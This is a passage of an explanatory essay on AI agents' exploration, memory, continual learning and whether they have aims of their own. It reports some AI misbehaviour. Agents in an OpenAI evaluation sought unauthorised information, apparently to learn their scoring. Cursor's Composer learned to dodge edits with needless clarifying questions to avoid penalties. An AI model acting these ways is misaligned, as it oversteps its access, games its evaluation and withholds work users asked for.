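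The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, because the standard harness treats every company's model alike. For comparing Astra with people, there is a good case for using the 99.9% score, because the people in the foundation's tests didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure presumably comes from runs with the adapter, since a model that did so well with the standard harness would have scored far more than 62.7%. The foundation noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them.

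Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model can gather information through its own actions and use it quickly. They don't show that it explores better than people, because the score counts moves made to learn the rules together with moves made to win. Astra may have saved moves mainly by planning better. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test built from games, separates exploring from planning by running a model both with and without giving it the rules.

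In the foundation's tests, the model was also told in its prompt that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. Astra therefore explored to reach a goal it had been given, while the potion game left the choice of goal open. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers themselves say closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

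### What can mislead testers

A model may already know what it appears to discover. Players have published recipes for Little Alchemy 2 online, so some of o1's 177 elements may have come from memory. The ARC Prize Foundation found a clearer sign of this when it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think one of its earlier tests. The model used the test's code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Keeping the games private only partly prevents this, because a company could still train a model on thousands of similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not.

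In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) claims that simple strategies are enough for all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and that a single blind move is enough for ten of them. This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's checks unless the claim refers mostly to the easy opening levels. However, the results above come from private games, and the foundation does not count scores on the public ones.

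An awkward format can have the opposite effect and hide an ability. *DiG-bench* rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games, cleared every level. The private games are harder and the text versions aren't exact copies, so the format doesn't explain all of the difference, but it may well explain some of it.

The order of the options matters too. In all 50 potion games, Claude favoured the potion at the top of the list. A tester who always put the same potion first might think that Claude preferred that particular potion, and a model that worked its way down the list could look like a systematic explorer. Shuffling the options helps reveal these effects. Molinaro and colleagues did so on every turn of a second game, about filling fishing nets, where switching to a different catch was often the better choice. Claude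 still switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, so its persistence wasn't just a preference for the top of the list.

Prompts can also supply the idea of exploring. The set-up that worked for GPT-4 included a hint to explore, and the main experiment didn't include the same set-up without the hint, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 would have explored as well with only the averages and the reasoning. Even telling a model only that there is a game to win suggests there is something to find out.

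Finally, reports can understate or overstate a harness's effect on scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. If 7.8% is the score that OpenAI tripled, Sol's comparable score would be about 23%. Astra also scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at full effort.

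Letting a model keep its own reasoning is different from giving it a strategy that people worked out. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. In a version of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus scored 0% with or without it, probably because the strategies its designers built in didn't suit that game.

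## Checking whether a system keeps what it finds out

An agent that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game on Monday may have to work them out again on Tuesday, depending on whether it stored them in its context, in an external memory such as a notes file, or in its weights.

### One discovery in three places

A coding agent prints an intermediate value to find out why a calendar program shows the wrong date. The value for a date in March is 2, so the agent concludes that the program numbers months from 0, starting with January.

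This result is now in the agent's context, and the agent can use it for the rest of the session, for example by writing 11 for December. But the context has a limited size, and in a long session the harness may drop the early part to make room. When the session ends, the whole context is lost. Unless the result is also recorded elsewhere, an agent that opens the program the next day will have no information about how the program counts months.

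The agent could also write "this program counts months from 0" in a notes file. The file survives the session, but it can affect a later choice only if the next day's agent opens it and acts on the note. That agent might search its notes for "wrong date" and miss one about months, or the note might be out of date because someone changed the program overnight. According to *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026), an advantage of external memory is that people can inspect it, edit it and move it to another agent.

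Finally, someone could train the model on a record of the session until it treats this program as counting from 0. The fact would then affect later work without taking up any of the context. But it would be hard to find among billions of weights and correct, and it would not carry over to other models. The training might also make the model count from 0 in programs that count from 1. If thousands of customers shared the weights, this error could affect all of them.

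### Whether learning in the context counts

Amayuelas and colleagues distinguish interaction-level exploration from model-level adaptation. In the first, an agent's actions change its context but not the function that turns a context into predictions. In the second, observations improve the part of the system that predicts its surroundings. That part can be outside the weights, like WorldLLM's written theories.

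Printing the month is clearly interaction-level exploration, but it is less clear whether the agent's better prediction afterwards is adaptation. Amayuelas and colleagues cite research suggesting that in-context learning works like Bayesian inference. On this view, pretraining gives the model many possible patterns, some more probable than others, and the context shifts the probabilities towards the patterns that fit it.

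For example, suppose the model starts with a 30% probability that the program counts months from 0. If it does, a March date will print 2 with probability 0.95. If it counts from 1, some other fault could still produce a 2, with probability 0.05. After the agent sees the 2, the probability that the program counts from 0 is

0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

The example shows that predictions can improve a great deal without any weight changing, though a real network may work less neatly.

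Amayuelas and colleagues object that only the model's input has changed and that the improvement disappears once the context is gone. The first objection is a weak reason to deny that the model has learned, because a perfect Bayesian reasoner also follows one fixed rule from evidence to beliefs, and we would still say that it learns. The second objection is more serious.

Patel thinks this could change. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he argues that models already show something like human continual learning within their contexts. This ability emerged because training rewarded models for using long sequences, not because anyone designed it separately, so he expects that they could learn to use even longer ones. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he gives the optimistic case that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps an AI system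 could hold six months of work in its context.

Patel doesn't think this is enough, because a context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. He also thinks people compress what they learn, and that this helps them apply it more generally.

When Patel asked how a system would hold on to everything it learned about a client, Sutton replied that in a continual learner "it just goes into the weights". He thinks there should be no separate store that the system could outgrow. He gave a deeper reason in his interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that training a language model creates new concepts and that this should not happen only once.

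The Bayesian example partly supports Sutton. The agent could recognise counting from 0 because it already had that pattern, but evidence can't raise the probability of a pattern that the model doesn't have. Still, a model can combine familiar patterns into new ones within its context, as Astra did when it invented a shorthand for unfamiliar games. How far this can go is an open question, and Sutton's argument depends much more on the answer than on whether models really learn in context.

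### How much stored experience helps

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared keeping experience in the context with keeping it in the weights. They tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or repairing queries for one database. The model worked through the tasks in each setting one after another. They scored only the attempts it made at each task before it had learned anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

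With nothing carried over, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. When the harness saved records of earlier attempts and put them in the context, the best version succeeded 49.4% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning, which changed a small set of extra weights, raised this to 51.6%. Changing the weights without using the records helped less than using the records alone.

With saved records, the agents also looked things up less often and finished sooner, which makes sense if they already knew how a database was organised. But they often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their answers. Reinforcement learning restored some of this checking, so updating the weights seems to have improved the agents' habits more than it added to their knowledge. The training required 16 attempts at each task in every round, which is practical in an experiment but not for someone who wants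 one bug fixed.

An external memory can also store other people's judgments of an agent's work. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights saved reports of whether their work had succeeded, along with later corrections. With this memory, an agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded on its first try 2.6 times as often as one that could only search a fixed set of documents. The memory also led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

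These agents improved on related tasks with clear feedback, but improving over months of ordinary work is harder. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, partly because irrelevant history crowds out what matters. It argues that better memory management could solve this without changing the model's weights. But having the right information isn't always enough. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a study in which agents discovered useful information in their surroundings and then failed to act on it.

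### Why new training damages old knowledge

When an agent stores a discovery by updating its weights, the training can abruptly destroy what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights can show why. Its output is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, where *a* and *b* are the inputs. Both weights start at 1, so the inputs (1, 1) give 2, which is correct. Someone then trains it on a new example, where the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because *b* is 0, only *w*₁ affects the answer, and training raises *w*₁ to 3. The new answer is right, but the inputs (1, 1) now give 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

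The network would get both answers right with different weights, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1. Training on the new example alone can't produce these weights, because nothing in that example changes *w*₂, but training on both examples together can. Mixing old data with new in this way is called replay. Another remedy is to limit changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. Here that would protect the old answer by keeping *w*₁ near 1, but the network would then get the new answer wrong.

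Large networks can store far more new material, but they forget too. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews studies in which further training weakened language models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. Further training also weakened the language models' safety training. Some of the damage is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task.

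Replay can work well at a larger scale. Hou and colleagues describe models with up to 10 billion weights that absorbed new collections of text with almost no loss, which engineers achieved by mixing in a little of the old text and adjusting the speed of training. This is much easier for a company that has the original data and a large new collection than for an agent that has just learned a single fact about a calendar.

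Developers also have reasons besides forgetting to keep released weights fixed. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says in the company's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust models partly because "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept changing might behave differently for different users, which he considers a problem for both security and consistency. A company also tests a particular set of weights before releasing it. If further training can weaken a model's safety training, the company would have to keep repeating those tests.

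### Methods that change the weights

Test-time training changes a model's weights after release to help it with the current input. For instance, it might train the model on a few examples of a puzzle before the model attempts another of the same kind. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that most such methods then reset the weights. So a change in weights during use doesn't show that a system keeps what it finds out. Nor is such a change necessary, since an agent with fixed weights can keep a great deal in its notes.

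SEAL, a 2025 method named after "self-adapting language models", lets a model write its own training material. Given a new passage, the model writes notes on facts that follow from it, and a program trains the model's weights on those notes. Reinforcement learning then rewards notes that lead to better answers. In its developers' tests, a model could answer more questions about a passage no longer in its context, but repeated updates made it forget earlier passages. Each candidate set of notes also needs its own round of training, which takes a lot of computation. Patel has suggested a similar method in which a model could call on training as a tool whenever a problem was too big for its context.

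Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His first remedy is to give each weight its own learned rate of change, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. His second is continual backpropagation, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually loses their variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and training determines which are useful. Javed said that developers couldn't just add these methods to an existing language model, but would have to train a new one with them from the start. He and Sutton hope to combine the pieces over the next couple of years, so the cure is still a research plan for large models.

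Cursor already changes the weights of its coding models using data from live use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it does this for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, a suggestion gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

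0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Training pushes Tab to make a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the improvement came mostly from leaving out bad ones.

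Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking that it doesn't do worse on a set of tests. In a comparative test with users, the agent's edits stayed in their code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

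Live training also taught Composer some bad habits. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Training reinforced the questions because they avoided a bad score, though they looked like attempts to find something out. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

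In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on corrections from programmers at Tencent instead of rewards. When a programmer replaced a suggestion, the system recorded the code the programmer finally kept and trained the model to produce it. Over five months, the share of suggestions programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. It rose by a similar amount among users outside the company, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's programmers.

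Dong and colleagues call this learning from experience, but people did much of the work. The main training set was a fixed collection of 50,000 examples, and the five-month rise came as engineers improved how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data. The training penalty was again −log *p* of code that people had written. The model's suggestions affected which corrections it received, but there is no evidence that it made any of them to find out how a user would respond. Dong and colleagues also worry that some corrections are only quick fixes, and that recording people's work endangers their privacy.

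### The position in late 2026

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected someone to solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The research from the second half of the year suggests this was too optimistic for general-purpose agents. These agents can keep notes, which often help, but nobody has shown that one steadily improves over months of varied work.

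Updating a model's weights from live use works at Cursor, where many users do similar things and quickly show whether a suggestion was good. But these updates don't necessarily last. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same outside model as Composer 2, so Composer 2.5 wouldn't automatically inherit anything Composer 2's weights had gained from its users.

For an individual user, then, an agent is still most likely to keep a discovery in a file. Javed instead wants a model that he can teach something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. In robotics, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system that adjusts while planning if, for example, an object is lighter than expected.

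### People who cannot keep new memories

People with severe amnesia are a good test of the argument that a system can't be an agent, however well it explores, if it loses everything it finds out.

In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, which helps store new memories. Afterwards, Molaison could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. The English musician Clive Wearing suffered similar damage from an infection in 1985, and new events often stayed in his mind for less than half a minute. Both men kept their language and much of what they had known before. Wearing could still play the piano and recognised his wife, though he might greet her as if they had been apart for years when she had only left the room.

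Both were still agents in the beliefs-and-desires sense. When Molaison did a crossword, he wrote in a word because he believed it fitted the clue. Like the man who opened a drawer, they could also seek experience, for example by asking who a visitor was. Agency on this account therefore does not require lasting memory of new events. Such memory matters more on Bratman's account, because it is hard to govern oneself by a policy over months without remembering adopting it.

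Like the prisoner, both men had become agents before their loss, so their cases don't show that someone who had never kept anything could be an agent. Children with early damage to the hippocampus don't show it either, because some of them still learn to speak, read and remember facts.

A language model with fixed weights resembles these patients in some ways. It has a large store of earlier knowledge and can use what has just happened, but it loses this new information when the conversation ends. Transformer makes a similar comparison, noting that the brain has a fast system for new memories as well as a slow one, and that language models have nothing like the fast one. The model can hold more recent information than Wearing can, because its context can fit a whole book.

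But the patients' brains could still change. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked Molaison to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. A chatbot with fixed weights and no notes would do no better on its thousandth attempt than on its first. The patients also kept many memories of their own lives, including what they had done and wanted, whereas pretraining gives a model mostly records of what other people did.

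The patients therefore show that forgetting new discoveries doesn't by itself rule out agency. But a frozen model may still not be an agent, because it may lack much else that the patients had.

Wearing also kept a diary in which he repeatedly wrote that he had just woken up for the first time. He crossed out earlier entries, though they were in his own handwriting, because he couldn't believe he had been awake when he wrote them. An AI agent that keeps a notes file must likewise rely on what is recorded there. If it ignores yesterday's note about the calendar, it will print the month again.

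## Asking who set the aim

Someone who accepts that an AI agent can look things up, run tests and keep notes may still deny that it has agency, because it gathers information only when a person tells it to. This version of the claim is about aims rather than data. It also conflates the idea that the agent is following an instruction with the idea that people made it into something that follows instructions.

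### Four levels of choice

An army scout sent to see whether a bridge is still standing gathers information because someone told him to. He is obviously an agent, since he chooses his route and decides what else is worth a look on the way. How much an instruction leaves open therefore matters, and it helps to separate four levels. Suppose a user asks for the best heat pump for her house:

- **Carrying out given steps.** A program downloads the same three price lists every morning.
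- **Choosing steps.** An agent decides which searches to run and which pages to open.
- **Choosing subgoals.** The agent decides that it needs to know how cold the local winters get, which nobody had mentioned.
- **Choosing final goals.** The system decides that heating this house is worth its attention in the first place.

One way to tell a subgoal from a final goal is to see whether the agent still pursues it after it stops being useful. If the user says she has decided to keep her gas boiler, an agent that looked into the winters only for her sake will stop. An agent that went on collecting weather records would have something more like a goal of its own.

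Chai and Railton observe that operators still specify most of current agents' end goals, leaving the agents free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this limit, since people and other animals revise their end goals. Even the model that invented its own training tasks did so for a reward that researchers had designed.

Most agents also wait to be started. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls this the activation problem. A system has to judge whether to act at all before it chooses how. He imagines a personal assistant that receives a warning from its user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It might handle each of these well and still be a nuisance if it interrupted the user three times.

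The fallback claim is false for subgoals. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had sought information they weren't authorised to have, apparently to learn how they were being scored. Agents can evidently look for things no one asked them to find, so giving an agent its final goal doesn't ensure that people would accept its subgoals. The report doesn't show that the agents had a final goal of their own, because knowing how a test is scored is useful to any system trying to do well on it.

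The remaining question is about final goals. Amayuelas and colleagues require a system to choose what to investigate only if it is to have open-ended curiosity. A defender of the fallback claim has to say that agency requires this choice too, and that an aim supplied from outside doesn't count.

### Aims that people did not choose

People didn't choose their basic drives either. Hunger and fear come from evolution, and babies prefer moderately surprising events without having decided to. Much of what people want later comes from their upbringing. A marine biologist may have become one because an aunt took her to look at rock pools. She is still an agent, so an aim's outside origin doesn't by itself rule out agency.

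Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an aim can be one's own if it has outside causes. Most of these arguments concern free will or moral responsibility, which may require more than agency does, but they are the best place to look for a difference between a trained model and a raised child.

Galen Strawson makes the most sweeping argument, that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. When a woman acts for a reason, she does what she does because of the way she is. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she would have to be responsible for being that way, so she would have to have chosen to be that way on the basis of some preferences or principles. But then she would have to be responsible for those too, which requires an earlier choice based on earlier principles, and so on. Nobody can complete this endless series of choices. Chance doesn't help, because she wouldn't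 have chosen a random event in her brain either.

This doesn't distinguish the model from the child, since the model's tendencies trace back to random weights and a collection of text, and the child's to genes and a family. Strawson also assumes that people act for reasons, so his argument can hardly show that they aren't agents.

Harry Frankfurt thought a desire is a person's own if they endorse it, however they came to have it. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him, while the other is glad of his and would want it back if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, the second addict acts on a desire that is his own. Frankfurt accepted that this would be true even if somebody had deliberately given a person both the desire and the endorsement.

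On this account, any difference between a model and a child must lie in what they are like now. A chatbot may write that it values honesty, but training probably rewarded that sentence along with the honest answers. A four-year-old who says that stealing is wrong is probably repeating something too. We take her more seriously at fifteen if she hands in a wallet she wanted to keep. We would have equivalent evidence for a model if its stated attitude changed what it did when its other tendencies favored the opposite.

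Many philosophers think Frankfurt was too relaxed about manipulation. Derk Pereboom tells four versions of a story in which a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists intervene in his brain while he deliberates, to make his reasoning selfish.
2. They programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
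4. He is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

In each version Plum endorses the desire he acts on. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't to blame in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is enough to change this. Some critics argue in the opposite direction, that the ordinary man is to blame and so the manipulated one is too. A trained model looks most like the programmed Plum, and a raised child looks most like the Plum whose family trained him, but Pereboom and these critics both treat those two versions alike. Plum weighs his reasons and acts on them in all four versions, so he is an agent whether or not he deserves blame.

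Alfred Mele's best-known case comes closer to separating them. Ann is a philosopher who works long hours because of values she has developed over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as able but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values overnight and give her values like Ann's. Beth now endorses her new devotion to work as sincerely as Ann does. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

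A newborn has no values to override, and neither does a network with random weights, so early childhood and pretraining look alike by this standard. They may differ later. A ten-year-old whose parents want her to play the piano can argue, skip her practice and eventually quit. When a company further trains a model that already has settled tendencies, the training program changes the weights whether or not the change fits those tendencies. This puts the model in something like Beth's position if the tendencies amounted to values, but otherwise there was nothing to bypass. Beth is still an agent on the beliefs-and-desires account, since she gets up, goes to the library and looks for a book.

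A company makes a model for a purpose, whereas evolution had no purpose in making people, but being made for a purpose does not seem to make something less of an agent. In an extreme case from Mele, a goddess assembles a human embryo atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man who does one particular thing she wants 30 years later. He otherwise lives a normal life. Mele leaves open whether the man acts freely, but it is hard to see why he would be any less of an agent than an identical man whose embryo formed in the usual way.

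A more important difference may be who can still change the aims. Parents lose most of their control as a child grows up, while a company can retrain its model or withdraw it at any time. Ferreira uses a related idea to classify agents. He calls an agent delegated if it acts on someone's behalf under a mandate that person can revoke. If nobody holds such a mandate, the agent is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside.

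By this rule a program that plays a game against itself is autonomous and a coding agent isn't, although the coding agent chooses far more of its own subgoals. Ferreira, who works for a company called Wyrde AI, offers a theory and no experiments. Still, his rule treats people sensibly. A solicitor acts under her client's mandate at work and under nobody's at home, and she is an agent in both places. (Her client can dismiss her but can't retrain her, and that extra power over AI systems deserves more attention than the mandate alone.)

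### What models do without a task

An outside origin doesn't settle the matter, but a system might still have no final goals. Several researchers have looked for such goals by giving models no task and recording what they do.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had ten cycles, and the model's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually just replied. Their prompt included the sentence, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

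The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

- **Projects (seven runs).** All the GPT-5 and o3 runs and one Grok run set themselves something to produce. One o3 agent took up ant colonies, devised a route-finding algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks bad paths, and wrote a simulation of it. It couldn't run the code, but found four bugs by working through it step by step.
- **Experiments on themselves (four runs).** A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes instead, recorded that the prediction had failed, and planned a new test with broader categories of action.
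- **Philosophy about their own nature (seven runs).** All three Opus runs did this. One started from the paradox of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to itself.

These agents weren't quite as free as the description suggests. The same prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed them to choose what to explore, which somewhat discouraged doing nothing. They also had only their own notes and one person to talk to, so there was little to investigate except ideas and themselves.

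Agents with more to look at don't necessarily do more. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic records from public services, such as a hospital's staffing tables or the proposals for a city budget. The folders contained problems an agent could find and deal with, such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was as open as "Do what you want."

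The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote no file and kept going until they ran out of turns or time. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary of the files instead, 86.0% of runs produced something, though only half of them read the records first.

Much of the reading couldn't have taught the agents anything new. Over all the runs, including those with the summary task, the agents spent 27.3% of their turns on files they had already read, and nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it. One Mistral agent opened the introductory file on its first turn and again on its fiftieth.

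But some of this inaction may have been reasonable. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and it had no way to ask for one. A new employee left alone with a hospital's staffing tables might also choose not to change them. Several of the models were small, and none was among the strongest of 2026.

A stronger model did a great deal more in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The study put 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had 30 hours and no task. The island and the agent's context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

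The agents built towers, climbed hills and played versions of basketball and bowling. One drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes to avoid repeating itself. Another cancelled its own record of 50 juggling catches after noticing that the cubes had never really left its hands, and tried again under stricter rules.

The agents clearly did some things in order to learn. One agent noticed that a block thrown during a jump went unusually far, and proposed that the block had picked up the speed of the jump. If so, a block thrown while falling should go less far. The agent tried this, and the block did go less far. Six of the 13 agents discovered the jumping throw, which the people who built the island hadn't known was possible.

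The agents later benefited from what they had learned. Cloos and colleagues gave them four set tasks and compared them with new agents that had never seen the island. In an hour, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, the Spire, while the new ones got 3.5. When the researchers deleted every mention of the jumping throw from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one. Mistaken notes could also hurt performance. Another agent had recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that belief was gone.

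However, the agents had a character file that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The harness prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, and their instructions included a warning against wasting time in a loop of empty replies. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the character file, but the results on learning come from agents that had it. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far less with the same file, so the model mattered too.

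Developers have studied free choice in a more limited way. In 2026 Anthropic tested which tasks its models prefer, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview tended to favour difficult ones. It was also the first of six models to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that leave more room for independent exploration. Choosing from a list someone else wrote is easier than thinking of something to do, but using a list makes models simpler to compare. In the potion game, a similar test, some models made the same potion over and over.

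### Aims or text about aims

These agents wrote a lot about what they wanted to do. Szeider thinks their training on human writing is a more plausible explanation for this than self-awareness. That writing includes many stories about machines that become conscious and wonder what they are, and a prompt telling a model that it exists in cycles could easily be the opening of such a story.

Models' descriptions of themselves are also poor evidence. Szeider gave each model the records of all 18 runs and had it rate its own level of conscious experience from 1 to 10, as though it had produced them. The ratings depended heavily on which model gave them. GPT-5 gave the GPT-5 records an average of 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same records 7.3.

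Still, an agent can have an aim that it copied. A boy may take up football because his friends play, and a year later be practising alone in the rain. Whether he has the aim depends on whether it now guides what he does, and there are ways to check this in a model.

One test is to change the wording of the prompt, since an aim should survive changes that have nothing to do with it. Kozachek and Srivastava found that how often a model produced something varied with the wording and even between repeated runs. The models' ranking was steadier. Those that produced something most often in the public-service folders also tended to rank highest in a nearly empty folder, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. That suggests a lasting tendency, but not necessarily an aim. The most productive model, Apertus, produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in most of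 the runs where it wrote files, the files contained only generic filler.

Repeating the run is another check, but the results need careful interpretation. Szeider set most of the models to choose nearly always the most probable next token, so the three Opus runs may have been alike partly for that reason, although Grok had the same kind of setting and still produced all three patterns. Differences between runs don't count strongly against aims either. The island agents began identically and took up different pursuits, as identical twins often do. Consistency within a run is more informative, especially if we can find out what sustains it. One test would be to delete the list of finished figures from the notes of the agent that drew them, and see whether it starts the series again or takes up something else.

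The most demanding check is whether an agent keeps an aim even when doing so has drawbacks. On the island, one agent threw the ring into the sea while experimenting with it and immediately switched to an "achievable and meaningful" project, building a heart out of cubes in memory of the ring. An agent that merely wrote well about having projects could do the same. Cloos and colleagues count such lightly held goals as a sign of play. They may be right, but goals held this lightly are weak evidence of a lasting aim.

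The same agent was more persistent about the Spire. It tried to climb it in the first hour and failed. An hour later, after its context had been reset, it found that it could place the rock to gain height, tried again with the rock and some cubes, and reached the top. We would expect the agent to find a new way to reach an old goal if that goal was guiding its behaviour. But it had little else it needed to do, so it gave up almost nothing by trying again. A stricter test would make each attempt use up something the agent needed for its other projects, such as half of its cubes.
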